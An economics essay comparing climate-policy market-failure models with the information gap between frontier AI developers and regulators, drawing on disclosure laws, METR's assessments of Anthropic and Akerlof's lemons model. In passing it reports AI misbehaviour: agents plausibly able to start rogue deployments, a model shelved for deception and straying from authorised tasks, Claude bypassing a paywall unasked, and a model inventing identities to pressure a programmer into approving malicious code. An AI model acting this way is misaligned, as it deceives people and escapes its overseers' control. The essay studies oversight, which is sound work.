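# Information asymmetry between AI developers and regulators as a separate market failure

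## What does the two-failure model of climate policy assume that a regulator can see?

Information asymmetry exists when one party to a decision knows relevant facts that another lacks, as when the seller of a used car knows about faults that the buyer doesn't. Governments that regulate artificial intelligence are in the buyer's position, because the companies that build the most capable models run the tests, keep the logs and observe the failures. A regulator mostly learns what those companies choose to disclose or what the law makes them disclose. Economists usually justify regulation by identifying a market failure, in which people responding to market prices produce a worse result for society than they could have. It is unclear whether the information gap is a market failure in its own right or only makes other failures harder to fix, and the answer affects which tools a government should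 use.

Climate economics already has a model of a technology with two market failures at once. In this two-failure model, pollution costs the polluter nothing, and the benefits of research partly go to other firms. The model gives each problem its own policy instrument, such as a tax, a subsidy, a standard or a duty to report.

### One factory, two failures

A steelworks might emit 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and pay nothing for it. It does pay for labour and iron ore, so it has a reason to economise on both. *A Tale of Two Market Failures* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2004) uses a similar polluting factory to explain an externality, which is a significant effect of an activity that falls, at least partly, on people other than those who control it.

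Suppose each tonne of emissions does $50 of harm to other people, and the steelworks could avoid half of its emissions at $20 a tonne and the other half at $80. With no policy, it avoids none. Under a tax of $50 a tonne, it cuts the cheaper half, because $20 is less than $50, and pays the tax on the rest. At current costs, that is also the best result for society, since spending $80 to prevent $50 of harm would be a waste. The government needs a count of tonnes and an estimate of the harm each one does, but it doesn't need to know what the steelworks would spend to avoid them.

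Suppose the steelworks could develop a filter that cuts the $80 to $30. With the tax in force, the filter would save $20 on each of 50,000 tonnes, which makes $1 million a year, or $10 million over ten years, ignoring interest. The research costs $15 million, so the steelworks does not do it. But a rival with an identical plant, under the same tax, could copy the design and save another $10 million, so the two plants together would gain $20 million from $15 million of research. The rival's unpaid gain is a knowledge spillover. Patents let the innovator recover some of it, though Jaffe and colleagues regard that protection as inherently imperfect. Competition also pushes an innovator to sell below the full value of the invention, so customers get part of that value too. A research subsidy of slightly more than $5 million would make the research profitable for the steelworks.

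Without the tax, the filter is worth nothing to either plant, with or without a subsidy. This is why Jaffe and colleagues describe clean technology as "doubly underprovided by markets". They think a price on emissions, through a tax or tradable permits, is the most efficient single policy. Support for technology should accompany the price, and they warn that it can be a costly way to cut pollution if a government uses it instead.

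The paper came out as a discussion paper in 2004 and in a journal in 2005. *Technology Policy for Energy and the Environment* (2004), by the same authors, makes the same case at greater length. "Two failures" slightly simplifies the argument, because the technology side also includes spillovers from adoption. Early users show later ones that a device works, and manufacturers' costs fall with practice in ways that competitors can copy.

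### Tinbergen's rule

Stavins later called it a fundamental principle, in a 2010 article for the online magazine Grist, that two market failures require two policy instruments. He argued that carbon pricing and research support are both necessary and that neither is sufficient alone.

The principle goes back to the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen. Tinbergen (1952), in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, turned the usual economic model around. Instead of taking policy as given and solving for the outcome, he fixed the outcomes that a government wants and solved for the policy settings that would produce them. Tinbergen's rule, in its usual form, is that a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has independent targets. For the steel industry, with a tax *t* and a research subsidy *s*, a linear version looks like this:

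- cut in emissions = *a* × *t* + *b* × *s*
- increase in research = *c* × *t* + *d* × *s*

With both instruments, the government can hit any pair of targets, provided that *ad* − *bc* is not zero. If it is zero, the tax and the subsidy move emissions and research in the same proportions, so they act as a single instrument. With the tax alone, the government can choose *t* to hit the emissions target but must then accept whatever amount of research the second line gives.

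The rule concerns the number of instruments a government has, and it doesn't require each instrument to act on only one problem. In their longer chapter, Jaffe and colleagues cite David Popp's patent-based estimate that about a third of the response of energy use to energy prices came through new technology, so a carbon tax already does part of the subsidy's job. The rule does assume that the government can observe its targets. Whether an information gap adds a target, and so a third instrument, depends on what kind of problem the gap is.

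### What a carbon tax counts

A government can tax carbon dioxide emissions without measuring them at every exhaust pipe, which would be impractical. It can tax fossil fuel instead because, as Metcalf and Weisbach (2009) explain in *The Design of a Carbon Tax*, a unit of fuel emits the same amount of carbon whenever and wherever it is burned. Natural gas yields about 54 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units of energy, crude oil about 74, and coal between 93 and 104 depending on the grade.

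The regulator can also choose the point in the supply chain where emissions are easiest to count. When Metcalf and Weisbach wrote, the United States had 146 operating refineries and 247 million registered motor vehicles, so it made sense to tax petrol at the refinery. They estimated that, with similar choices for coal and gas, fewer than 3,000 collection points would cover 80% of the country's greenhouse gas emissions. More recently, the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, used 2022 data to estimate that a tax on fuel could cover about 76% of emissions.

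Some oil is made into asphalt and never burned, so its owner should get a tax credit. Other greenhouse gases come from many small sources that are hard to meter. Metcalf and Weisbach still thought a tax could cover almost 90% of emissions at modest extra cost.

The right tax rate is much less certain. In theory it should equal the harm from one more tonne of emissions, which nobody knows precisely. Metcalf and Weisbach advise starting from a crude estimate and letting an expert agency revise it as knowledge improves. Governments have done roughly that. The World Bank (2026), in *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions*, counted 87 carbon pricing policies, which cover just over 29% of global emissions at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne. The rest probably goes unpriced more because of politics than because of problems with measurement.

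The two-failure model assumes that the regulator can accurately measure how many tonnes a firm emits. The regulator doesn't need to know the firm's costs, and a rough estimate of the harm is enough. The polluter has no advantage in estimating that harm, because a steelmaker knows no more than the government about what a tonne of carbon dioxide will do to harvests in 2080. How well a tax works when the regulator has to guess at costs and harms is a separate and harder question.

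### Where Jaffe, Newell and Stavins put the missing information

The paper that sets out the two-failure model has a section titled "Incomplete Information". The parties in it are an inventor and an investor, then a builder and a buyer, and neither pair includes a regulator.

An inventor can judge the prospects of a new technology better than an outsider can. Investors know this, distrust the inventor's promises and demand a premium for the risk, so research gets less money than it would if everyone had the same information. Jaffe and colleagues treat this as worsening the spillover problem. In the other case, a builder or landlord decides how much to spend on energy efficiency, and a later buyer or tenant pays the energy bills. If the buyer cannot tell how much insulation will save, the builder cannot charge for it and may leave it out.

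In each case, a private party to a deal knows less than the other side, and the result is too little research or too slow an uptake of good equipment. One remedy is for the government to supply the information. The US Department of Energy, for instance, sent university engineers to audit small and medium-sized companies for free. The companies carried out about half of the recommended projects, from which Jaffe and colleagues infer that poor information was only part of the reason for not investing.

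Jaffe and colleagues mention the information gap between polluter and regulator only in two asides outside that section. When they explain why a government might subsidise private research instead of running its own laboratories, they remark that firms may know better which technologies are commercially feasible. In the longer chapter, they discuss standards that demand more than existing equipment can deliver. Regulators can assume that some improvement is possible but cannot know how much, so they must either ask for little or risk asking for the impossible. Both asides concern what it would take to pollute less, not how much a factory pollutes now. Leaving out the latter seems reasonable for carbon, since a regulator can work out a factory's emissions from its fuel invoices.

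### The same model with AI in it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The public bodies that deal with them are new. In the United States, the main one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in fiscal year 2026, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026). Britain has an AI Security Institute, and the European Union has an AI Office that supervises general-purpose models under its AI Act. Some American states, including California, have passed their own laws on frontier models.

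The pollution half of the model applies easily to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, lists market failures among the obstacles to managing AI risk. Many harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may invest too little in preventing them, and the incentive is weaker still when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The report gives the example of a system that people use to make fake intimate images of someone without consent, where the harm to the victim does not appear in the developer's accounts. Competition also weakens the incentive, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not.

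Safety research that rivals can copy is the counterpart of the steelworks' filter. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the standard argument for research grants to it. Safety research mostly produces intangible assets, for which economists find the most spillover, and its costs come up front. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This example is slightly awkward because the method also made chatbots far more pleasant to use, which gave companies a commercial reason to pay for it. The spillover argument looks stronger for work that protects outsiders but does not increase sales. The paper acknowledges that it is uncertain how much future research will be exploratory and easily copied.

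AI has no general equivalent of the tonne of emissions that climate policy can tax. Faivre and Cen say a tax base has to be something that officials can verify from records, data or reports. Utilities already meter the electricity and water that data centres use, so the climate model works almost unchanged for those side effects, although it is hard to separate AI from other computing. For catastrophic risk from frontier models, Faivre and Cen describe capability, probability and expected harm as speculative, so a tax would have to fall on a proxy, such as computing power, the volume of text that a model processes, or profit.

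Computing power, the most tempting of these because it resembles fuel, has no fixed conversion factor to danger. It is physical, expensive and concentrated in a fairly small number of data centres, but two models that took the same computing power to train can differ greatly in the danger they pose, depending on their training data, their safeguards and who has access. A tonne of coal of a given grade, by contrast, holds a known amount of carbon whoever burns it. If one developer uses an extra tenth of its computing power for safety tests and a competitor skips them, a tax on computing power charges the careful developer more. A company reduces its fuel tax by burning less carbon, but it can reduce a compute tax without becoming any safer, and safety improvements may not lower its bill.

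Climate policy also involves deep uncertainty, but that uncertainty is about how much harm each tonne of emissions causes, and polluters and governments share it. Some of the uncertainty about AI is also shared, since nobody, including developers, knows the odds of a catastrophe. The rest is one-sided, because a developer has run tests on its model and the regulator has not seen the results.

Economists divide such private information into hidden knowledge and hidden action. Hidden knowledge is facts that only one side knows, such as the steelworks' $20 and $80, or a frontier developer's test results and the cost of making its model safer. Hidden action is conduct that outsiders cannot observe, such as a factory manager switching off a soot scrubber at night to save money, or a developer's staff barely looking for problems before a release. A carbon tax on fuel copes with both, because it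 works without the firm's cost figures and the manager cannot change the amount of carbon in a tonne of coal.

An AI regulator can't directly see a company's test results or how much care it takes, and it needs a different approach to each. A test result already exists, usually in a file, and a law can oblige the company to hand it over. Care leaves much less evidence, so the regulator has to infer it from outcomes or send someone to watch. A rule aimed at one can also affect the other, since a company that must report every alarming result has a reason to run fewer tests.

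## What do AI developers know that regulators do not?

A frontier developer has private knowledge of roughly six things: what its unreleased models can do, how they performed in tests, how its staff use them, what has gone wrong, how well its safeguards work, and how fast its research is moving. Outsiders learn some of this from the company's publications, from evaluators it admits, from the press, and from a few legal duties to report. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares those duties as they stood in January 2026 and is the source of the legal deadlines in this table.

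| What the developer knows | Who outside can learn it | How late |
|---|---|---|
| What an unreleased model can do | Evaluators whom the company invites | Everyone else waits for the release, or never finds out if there isn't one |
| Test results | Readers of the company's published reports; the EU's AI Office, in more detail | Usually at release |
| How staff use models inside the company | California and New York officials, in a confidential summary | Up to three months |
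| Failures and near misses | The same officials, if the failure counts as a critical safety incident | 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, otherwise 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California |
| How well safeguards work | Invited evaluators; anyone who attacks a released model | No fixed time |
| How fast research is moving | Invited evaluators; readers of the company's risk reports | Up to about six months |

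The six-month figure in the last row is Anthropic's own reporting cycle. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, the company published a risk report in mid-August 2026 that covered February to July, so some of the information in it was half a year old.

Regulators can find out about a model much more easily once it is on sale. Users complain about it, academics test it, journalists write about it and competitors examine it, whether or not the company helps. Most of what developers know and regulators do not is about models that are not yet on sale or never will be.

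### A release that internal tests stopped

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026 but shelved it because of the results of internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. The public learned of the decision from the newspaper's report, which Reuters relayed on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

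OpenAI deserves some credit in this case for acting on a bad result at some commercial cost. But it also set the standard, ran the tests and decided what the results meant. A regulator relying on news reports could not tell how far short the model fell, or whether OpenAI had sold an earlier model that fell just as short.

The state laws would probably not have filled the gap. Kwon and Casper explain that California and New York require a public transparency report when a developer makes a new frontier model available to a third party. A company that withdraws a model before release doesn't have to publish one. If OpenAI's staff used the model extensively in the meantime, state officials might have received a confidential summary of the risks up to three months later.

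### Models at work inside the company

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not it ever releases the model. Kwon and Casper argue that this can be riskier than public use. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. A chatbot on a website cannot run code on its developer's servers, but an internal research agent may be able to read the company's code, start training runs and give instructions to other AI systems. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their most capable models to themselves for a while.

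Outsiders see when a model launches, but the date it became available to most of the company's employees may be more informative, because by launch the model may already have helped build its successor. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, identifies this internal release date as one of the most useful facts Anthropic gave outside evaluators.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, got an unusually wide view of how AI companies use their own models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write out before answering, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run on their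 own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected that to change within months.

The companies couldn't veto METR's public report, but any of them could leave silently before approving the use of its information, so a reader can't tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. They could also redact or anonymise what they had shared, and METR noted these changes only where it thought they mattered a lot for its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It said it did this because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

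### Knowing whom to ask

A regulator normally first establishes that an activity falls within its jurisdiction, then compels the company to disclose information, checks whether the company has complied with the rules and, if not, enforces them. Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment disrupts this process at the first step. Whether the law covers a system depends on facts such as how much computing power went into training it, what it can do and how the company uses it, but the regulator has no power to demand those facts until it has established that the law applies.

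Developers may know that a model exists when regulators do not. Suppose a company trains a very large model and uses it only to automate its own research. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would arguably oblige the company to hand over code, training data and the model itself "on request", but the Department of Energy would first have to know that the model existed. The bill's main penalty is a ban on deployment, which it defines as giving access to someone outside the company. The company could break the law for years, and officials would find out only from a whistleblower or when the company released the model.

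The regulator's problem depends on how well known the developer is. It is public knowledge that Anthropic and OpenAI train frontier models, and an official with the right powers could request information from either. The official might still not know what to ask for, because nobody outside these companies has a list of their internal models. The problem is larger with a developer that nobody is watching, because officials would need information about it before they knew to request any.

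New York requires large frontier developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew every two years, so that regulators know which companies they are. The register lists the developers but not their internal systems. California has no register. Both states ask about models that a company uses "extensively" internally, but neither defines "extensively".

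Developers also change their internal models more often than they report on them. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February, with new training and new tools. By March it may be a substantially different system, but the company decides whether any one change was big enough to report.

None of this is unique to AI as a technology. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit trial protocols to the regulator before testing on people. In both industries, the law applies well before anything reaches a customer. A duty on AI companies to come forward would also get information to regulators early, but it relies on each company to admit that the duty applies to it.

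### Failures and weak safeguards

During an internal statistics project, Anthropic's model Claude got around a fee-based paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia, although nobody had asked it to. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says, in its list of related stories, that the news site Axios reported this and Anthropic confirmed it. Anthropic said Claude reached no individual voter records. The failure was small and probably well short of what a state would call a critical safety incident, but a regulator would want to know how often such failures happen, and only the companies can count them.

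Outsiders can test the safeguards on a public model by trying to break them, but they can test the systems that monitor a company's internal agents only if the company invites them. OpenAI did this in 2026, and in three weeks two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found vulnerabilities in its monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems. Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this, so even the invited evaluators are relying on the company's word.

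### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The pace of research is the hardest of these facts to see from outside and the one evaluators have examined most closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses how much faster Anthropic is improving its models than it used to, and how much of the speedup comes from AI doing part of the work.

According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered: measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used in each stage, benchmark scores for unreleased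 models, internal analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds employee surveys to the list. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

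The public can see only one part of the evidence, a benchmark index. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one number, and Anthropic keeps its own version of that index. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores since October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other reasonable ways of analysing the data, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted about equally well. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because the earlier figures for Anthropic's models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A reader could therefore use the index alone to defend anything from a slight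 acceleration to a near tripling. METR's confidence in "about twice" also rests on evidence that the reader can't see.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. It thought other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest.

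Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published text, but METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Bot Mutiny, this included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa quotes METR as writing that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

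Anthropic has a fairly good reason not to publish the withheld pages. If they would help competitors go faster, publishing them would add to the acceleration that METR was measuring. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information would be useful to malicious actors. Both reasons are weaker when a regulator reads the evidence in confidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the evidence, a suggestion he takes from the journalist Kelsey Piper.

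Because the access was voluntary, Anthropic was able to drop a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and that a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

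### What outsiders can work out for themselves

Mowshowitz says that people inside the companies had said for months that AI was speeding up their research, and that outsiders should have believed them. Still, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also grants that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump, with no lasting change in pace. The acceleration is clear only when the chart includes the unreleased models.

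Outsiders can also reason backwards from a published number, as Cotra (2026) does in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to estimate the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Progress in AI comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If each had contributed half, and only the algorithms sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Better algorithms in turn come from researchers' labour and from the computing power for their experiments. If those two matter equally and only labour increases, it has to increase by the square of the gain in algorithms, or four to nine times. She then raises this to perhaps ten, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use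 up the easy ones.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times. The two figures are surprisingly close, though the staff voted with emoji on Slack and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption that only labour gets a boost. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments, and some of the acceleration comes from that extra computing power. Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, whereas METR attributes 80% to it. METR's finding about training compute doesn't resolve this objection, because experiments use separate computing power. Anthropic's records presumably show how much computing power its experiments used, so the company could quickly settle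 much of this argument, while outsiders have to rely on models and assumptions.

### One estimate in two versions

In August 2026, Anthropic had already said publicly that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR read a private version of that risk report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied research was going 1.97 times as fast. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative for readers than "less than two".

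The public wording accurately described the central estimate, which was below two, but left out how close to two it was and how unsure the company was about it. Those omissions matter because of a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI's work on AI research is a plausible cause. Readers of the public version would have concluded that Anthropic was below the threshold, while readers of the private version couldn't have been sure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning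 threshold.

In early November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic's public position changed from "not yet" to "met" in about three months.

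METR also reviewed the same section of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, and found that the evidence did not support the conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. The company had relied on a survey of its own staff with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model. It noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, so an ordinary reader had little to check it against.

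### What governments know and developers do not

Governments have private information too. A developer can measure whether its model helps with a step in making a biological weapon. An intelligence agency may know which groups are trying to make one and what they are stuck on. Estimating the danger requires both kinds of information, but the agency usually cannot tell the company what it knows.

A government can also compare companies. Each developer knows its own failures and perhaps hears rumours about its competitors', whereas officials in California and New York are entitled to confidential summaries from every large developer their laws cover. For now this advantage is mostly theoretical, because the summaries omit the underlying data and, as Kwon and Casper stress, neither state can verify them. In the spring METR probably had a better view across companies than any regulator, and it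 took care not to invite comparisons between them.

A public body is sometimes present when an AI model misbehaves. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to press a real programmer into approving malicious code. The institute says it has found no evidence of real-world harm.

### What nobody knows

The information asymmetry between an AI developer and a regulator consists of what the regulator does not now know but would learn if it could read every company file and question every employee. No disclosure law can provide information beyond that, because the developer does not have it either.

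METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic come fairly close to that experiment. Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of at most 1.3 times, while METR's central estimate, made with inside access, was about 2. The difference gives a rough idea of how much access helps. But METR's range still ran from 1.3 to 3 at the end. Some of that uncertainty may come from things Anthropic knew and METR did not see, but most of it probably doesn't, since METR reports that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to interpret the evidence, and according to Brinsa they had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

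Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as models improve. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests have saturated, meaning models score so close to the maximum that the tests no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one. The risk of losing control of AI is even harder to measure. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for finding out whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on them.

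Information asymmetry and shared ignorance need different remedies. Asymmetry is comparatively easy to fix because someone already has the information, and the law can require them to disclose it or admit an inspector. Shared ignorance calls for research into better tests and, until those exist, rules that work even when nobody knows the answer. A regulator that confuses the two will either demand documents that do not exist or pay for research into something a company already has on file.

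The remedies for information asymmetry and for shared ignorance overlap. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while the evidence consists of opaque judgements, so outside researchers may need the data that companies withhold to reduce the ignorance that developers and regulators share.

In an intermediate case, a company doesn't know something because it hasn't looked. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous content. According to ai.rud.is, the company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it raised its estimate of one category of chemical and biological risk after the fact. A law requiring Anthropic to disclose everything it knew would not have revealed the gap for most of a year, but a duty to check the filters every month might have caught it sooner.

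Anthropic's February staff survey had two kinds of fault. One response was miscounted, which anyone with the raw answers could have corrected. But the raw answers would not have shown how much AI was speeding up the research, because Anthropic had asked too few people and given them too few options. METR recommended a better survey to fix this.

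## Is the gap a market failure of its own or a limit on regulation?

The best-known economic model of hidden information is about used cars. Akerlof (1970) wrote *The Market for "Lemons"* to explain why a car that has just left the showroom sells for so much less than a new one. An owner learns over time whether a car is good or a lemon, meaning a bad one, but a buyer cannot tell. Good cars and lemons therefore sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owner of a good car, who keeps it, so most of the cars for sale are lemons.

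The same thing could happen with AI models. Suppose 100 developers each have one model to sell, and half the models are safe, meaning they won't leak the customer's data or write code full of security holes. Buyers value a safe model at 100 and an unsafe one at 40. A safe model costs its developer 80 and an unsafe one 30.

If buyers could tell the models apart, all 100 would sell. Each safe model would create a gain of 20 and each unsafe one a gain of 10, for a total of 1,500. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer at most the average value, 70, which is less than the 80 that a safe model costs. Developers of safe models leave, buyers realise that only unsafe models remain, and the price settles between 30 and 40. The total gain falls to 500, even though buyers would have paid more for a safe model than it costs.

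Whether the market collapses depends on how many models are safe. If the safe share is *s*, buyers offer 40 + 60*s*, which reaches 80 when *s* is two-thirds. With 70 safe models out of 100, the price would be 82 and everyone would trade. But any safe developer could save 50 by selling an unsafe model at almost the same price, so the number of safe models probably wouldn't stay at 70. Making a model safe adds 60 of value for 50 of cost, but it raises the average value, and therefore the price, by only 0.6. Akerlof's general point is that the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group.

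In his formal version, the market disappears completely. Quality *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 2, owners value a car at *x*, and buyers value it at 1.5*x*. At a price *p*, owners offer only cars with quality below *p*, so the average quality is *p*/2 and buyers value the cars at 0.75*p* on average. Nobody will buy at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

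### The regulator is not a customer

The buyer in Akerlof's market loses out because he has to decide whether to buy without knowing what he is getting, but a regulator isn't buying anything. Suppose customers can see exactly how safe each model is and the regulator can't. If a model can hurt only the customer who signed the contract, all 100 models sell for the full gain of 1,500, and the regulator's ignorance doesn't reduce the gain.

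Now suppose that each unsafe model also does 50 of harm to people outside the contract. Informed customers still buy it, because it is worth 40 to them and costs 30, and society loses 40 on each sale. Everyone in the trade knows what they are doing, so this is an ordinary externality, like the steelworks' emissions. A regulator who could tell the models apart would charge 50 for each unsafe one and end those sales. A regulator who could not might charge every model the average harm, 25. That would end the unsafe sales, but it would end the safe ones too, because a safe model yields a gain of only 20. (A flat charge of 15 would stop only the unsafe models, but the regulator would need to know the customers' values and the developers' costs to choose it.)

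Society therefore loses 1,000, the whole gain from the safe models, because of the regulator's ignorance. That ignorance would cause no loss if outsiders came to no harm. On this view, the information gap is an obstacle to fixing the externality, not a market failure in itself.

Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, explains the market failure in AI mostly as harm to people who didn't choose the technology. His example is an AI tool that writes code. Programmers who use a faulty tool produce worse software, but the people who use the finished program suffer most. Kolt compares this indirect, diffuse harm to carbon emissions. He adds "for completeness" that programmers may be unable to judge how secure the code is, so they don't pay more for a safer tool.

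US government practice seems to give the opposite view only weak support. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2010) explains in its guidelines for economic analysis that the White House budget office recognises three kinds of market failure: externalities, market power, and inadequate or asymmetric information. But the executive order that the guidelines cite is about failures of private markets. Misinformed customers fit that description more easily than an official who doesn't know enough to write a good rule.

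### Customers, insurers, investors and employees

The case for a separate failure is that many people besides the regulator make decisions without seeing a developer's test results.

Business customers most closely resemble Akerlof's buyers. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that uncertainty about risk is a major reason why large companies hesitate to adopt AI, and they call this a market failure. In their model, an AI project is worth *E* − *λσ* to a company, where *E* is the expected return, *σ* is how widely the return might vary, and *λ* is how much the company dislikes risk. Suppose the expected return is $10 million and *λ* is 0.5. If the customer knows that *σ* is $6 million, the project is worth $7 million to it. If it has to assume that *σ* is $16 million because it can't see the developer's tests, the project is worth only $2 million, and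 even a careful developer may lose the sale.

This is an argument rather than a measurement, and the formula doesn't separate what the developer is hiding from what nobody knows. Sellers also have ways to reassure buyers, such as the guarantees and brand names Akerlof mentions. Indemnities are a kind of guarantee, and Tomei and colleagues report that some AI providers offer unlimited ones to keep up sales. Safe developers could also publish their test results, if customers would believe them.

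A developer that applies for liability insurance knows about its near misses, but the insurer may not. Akerlof discusses a similar problem with medical insurance for people over 65. When the premium rises, the healthiest people drop out, which leaves the insurer with worse risks and pushes the premium up again. In a 1956 American survey, hospital insurance covered 63% of people aged 45 to 54 but only 31% of those over 65. An insurer that charges every AI developer the same premium could end up with the careless ones.

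Insurers also face the problem of hidden action. Stiglitz's *The Revolution of Information Economics* gives the example of health insurers who can't observe who smokes. Each smoker raises everyone's premium, and insurers limit cover so that customers still have a reason to look after themselves. A developer that quietly cut back on testing could likewise raise other developers' premiums. Tomei and colleagues also point out that many products rely on the same underlying models, so one flaw could cause losses in several industries at once. Insurers would face that risk even if they could read all of a developer's files.

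Investors are better off, because securities law already requires companies to tell them about important risks, as Anthropic did in its November filings. Employees probably have the smallest problem of the four, but an engineer who would accept lower pay to work for a careful company still can't easily compare companies before joining, so being careful helps a company's hiring less than it should.

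All of these losses could occur even if AI never harmed anyone outside the contract, so they don't depend on the externality. But customers mostly care about harm to themselves. A hospital wants to know whether a model misreads scans, but it has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Perfectly informed customers would therefore do little about most catastrophic risks. Insurers might do more, because they have to pay for harm to outsiders when a court holds the developer liable.

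### A lemons market with 330 participants

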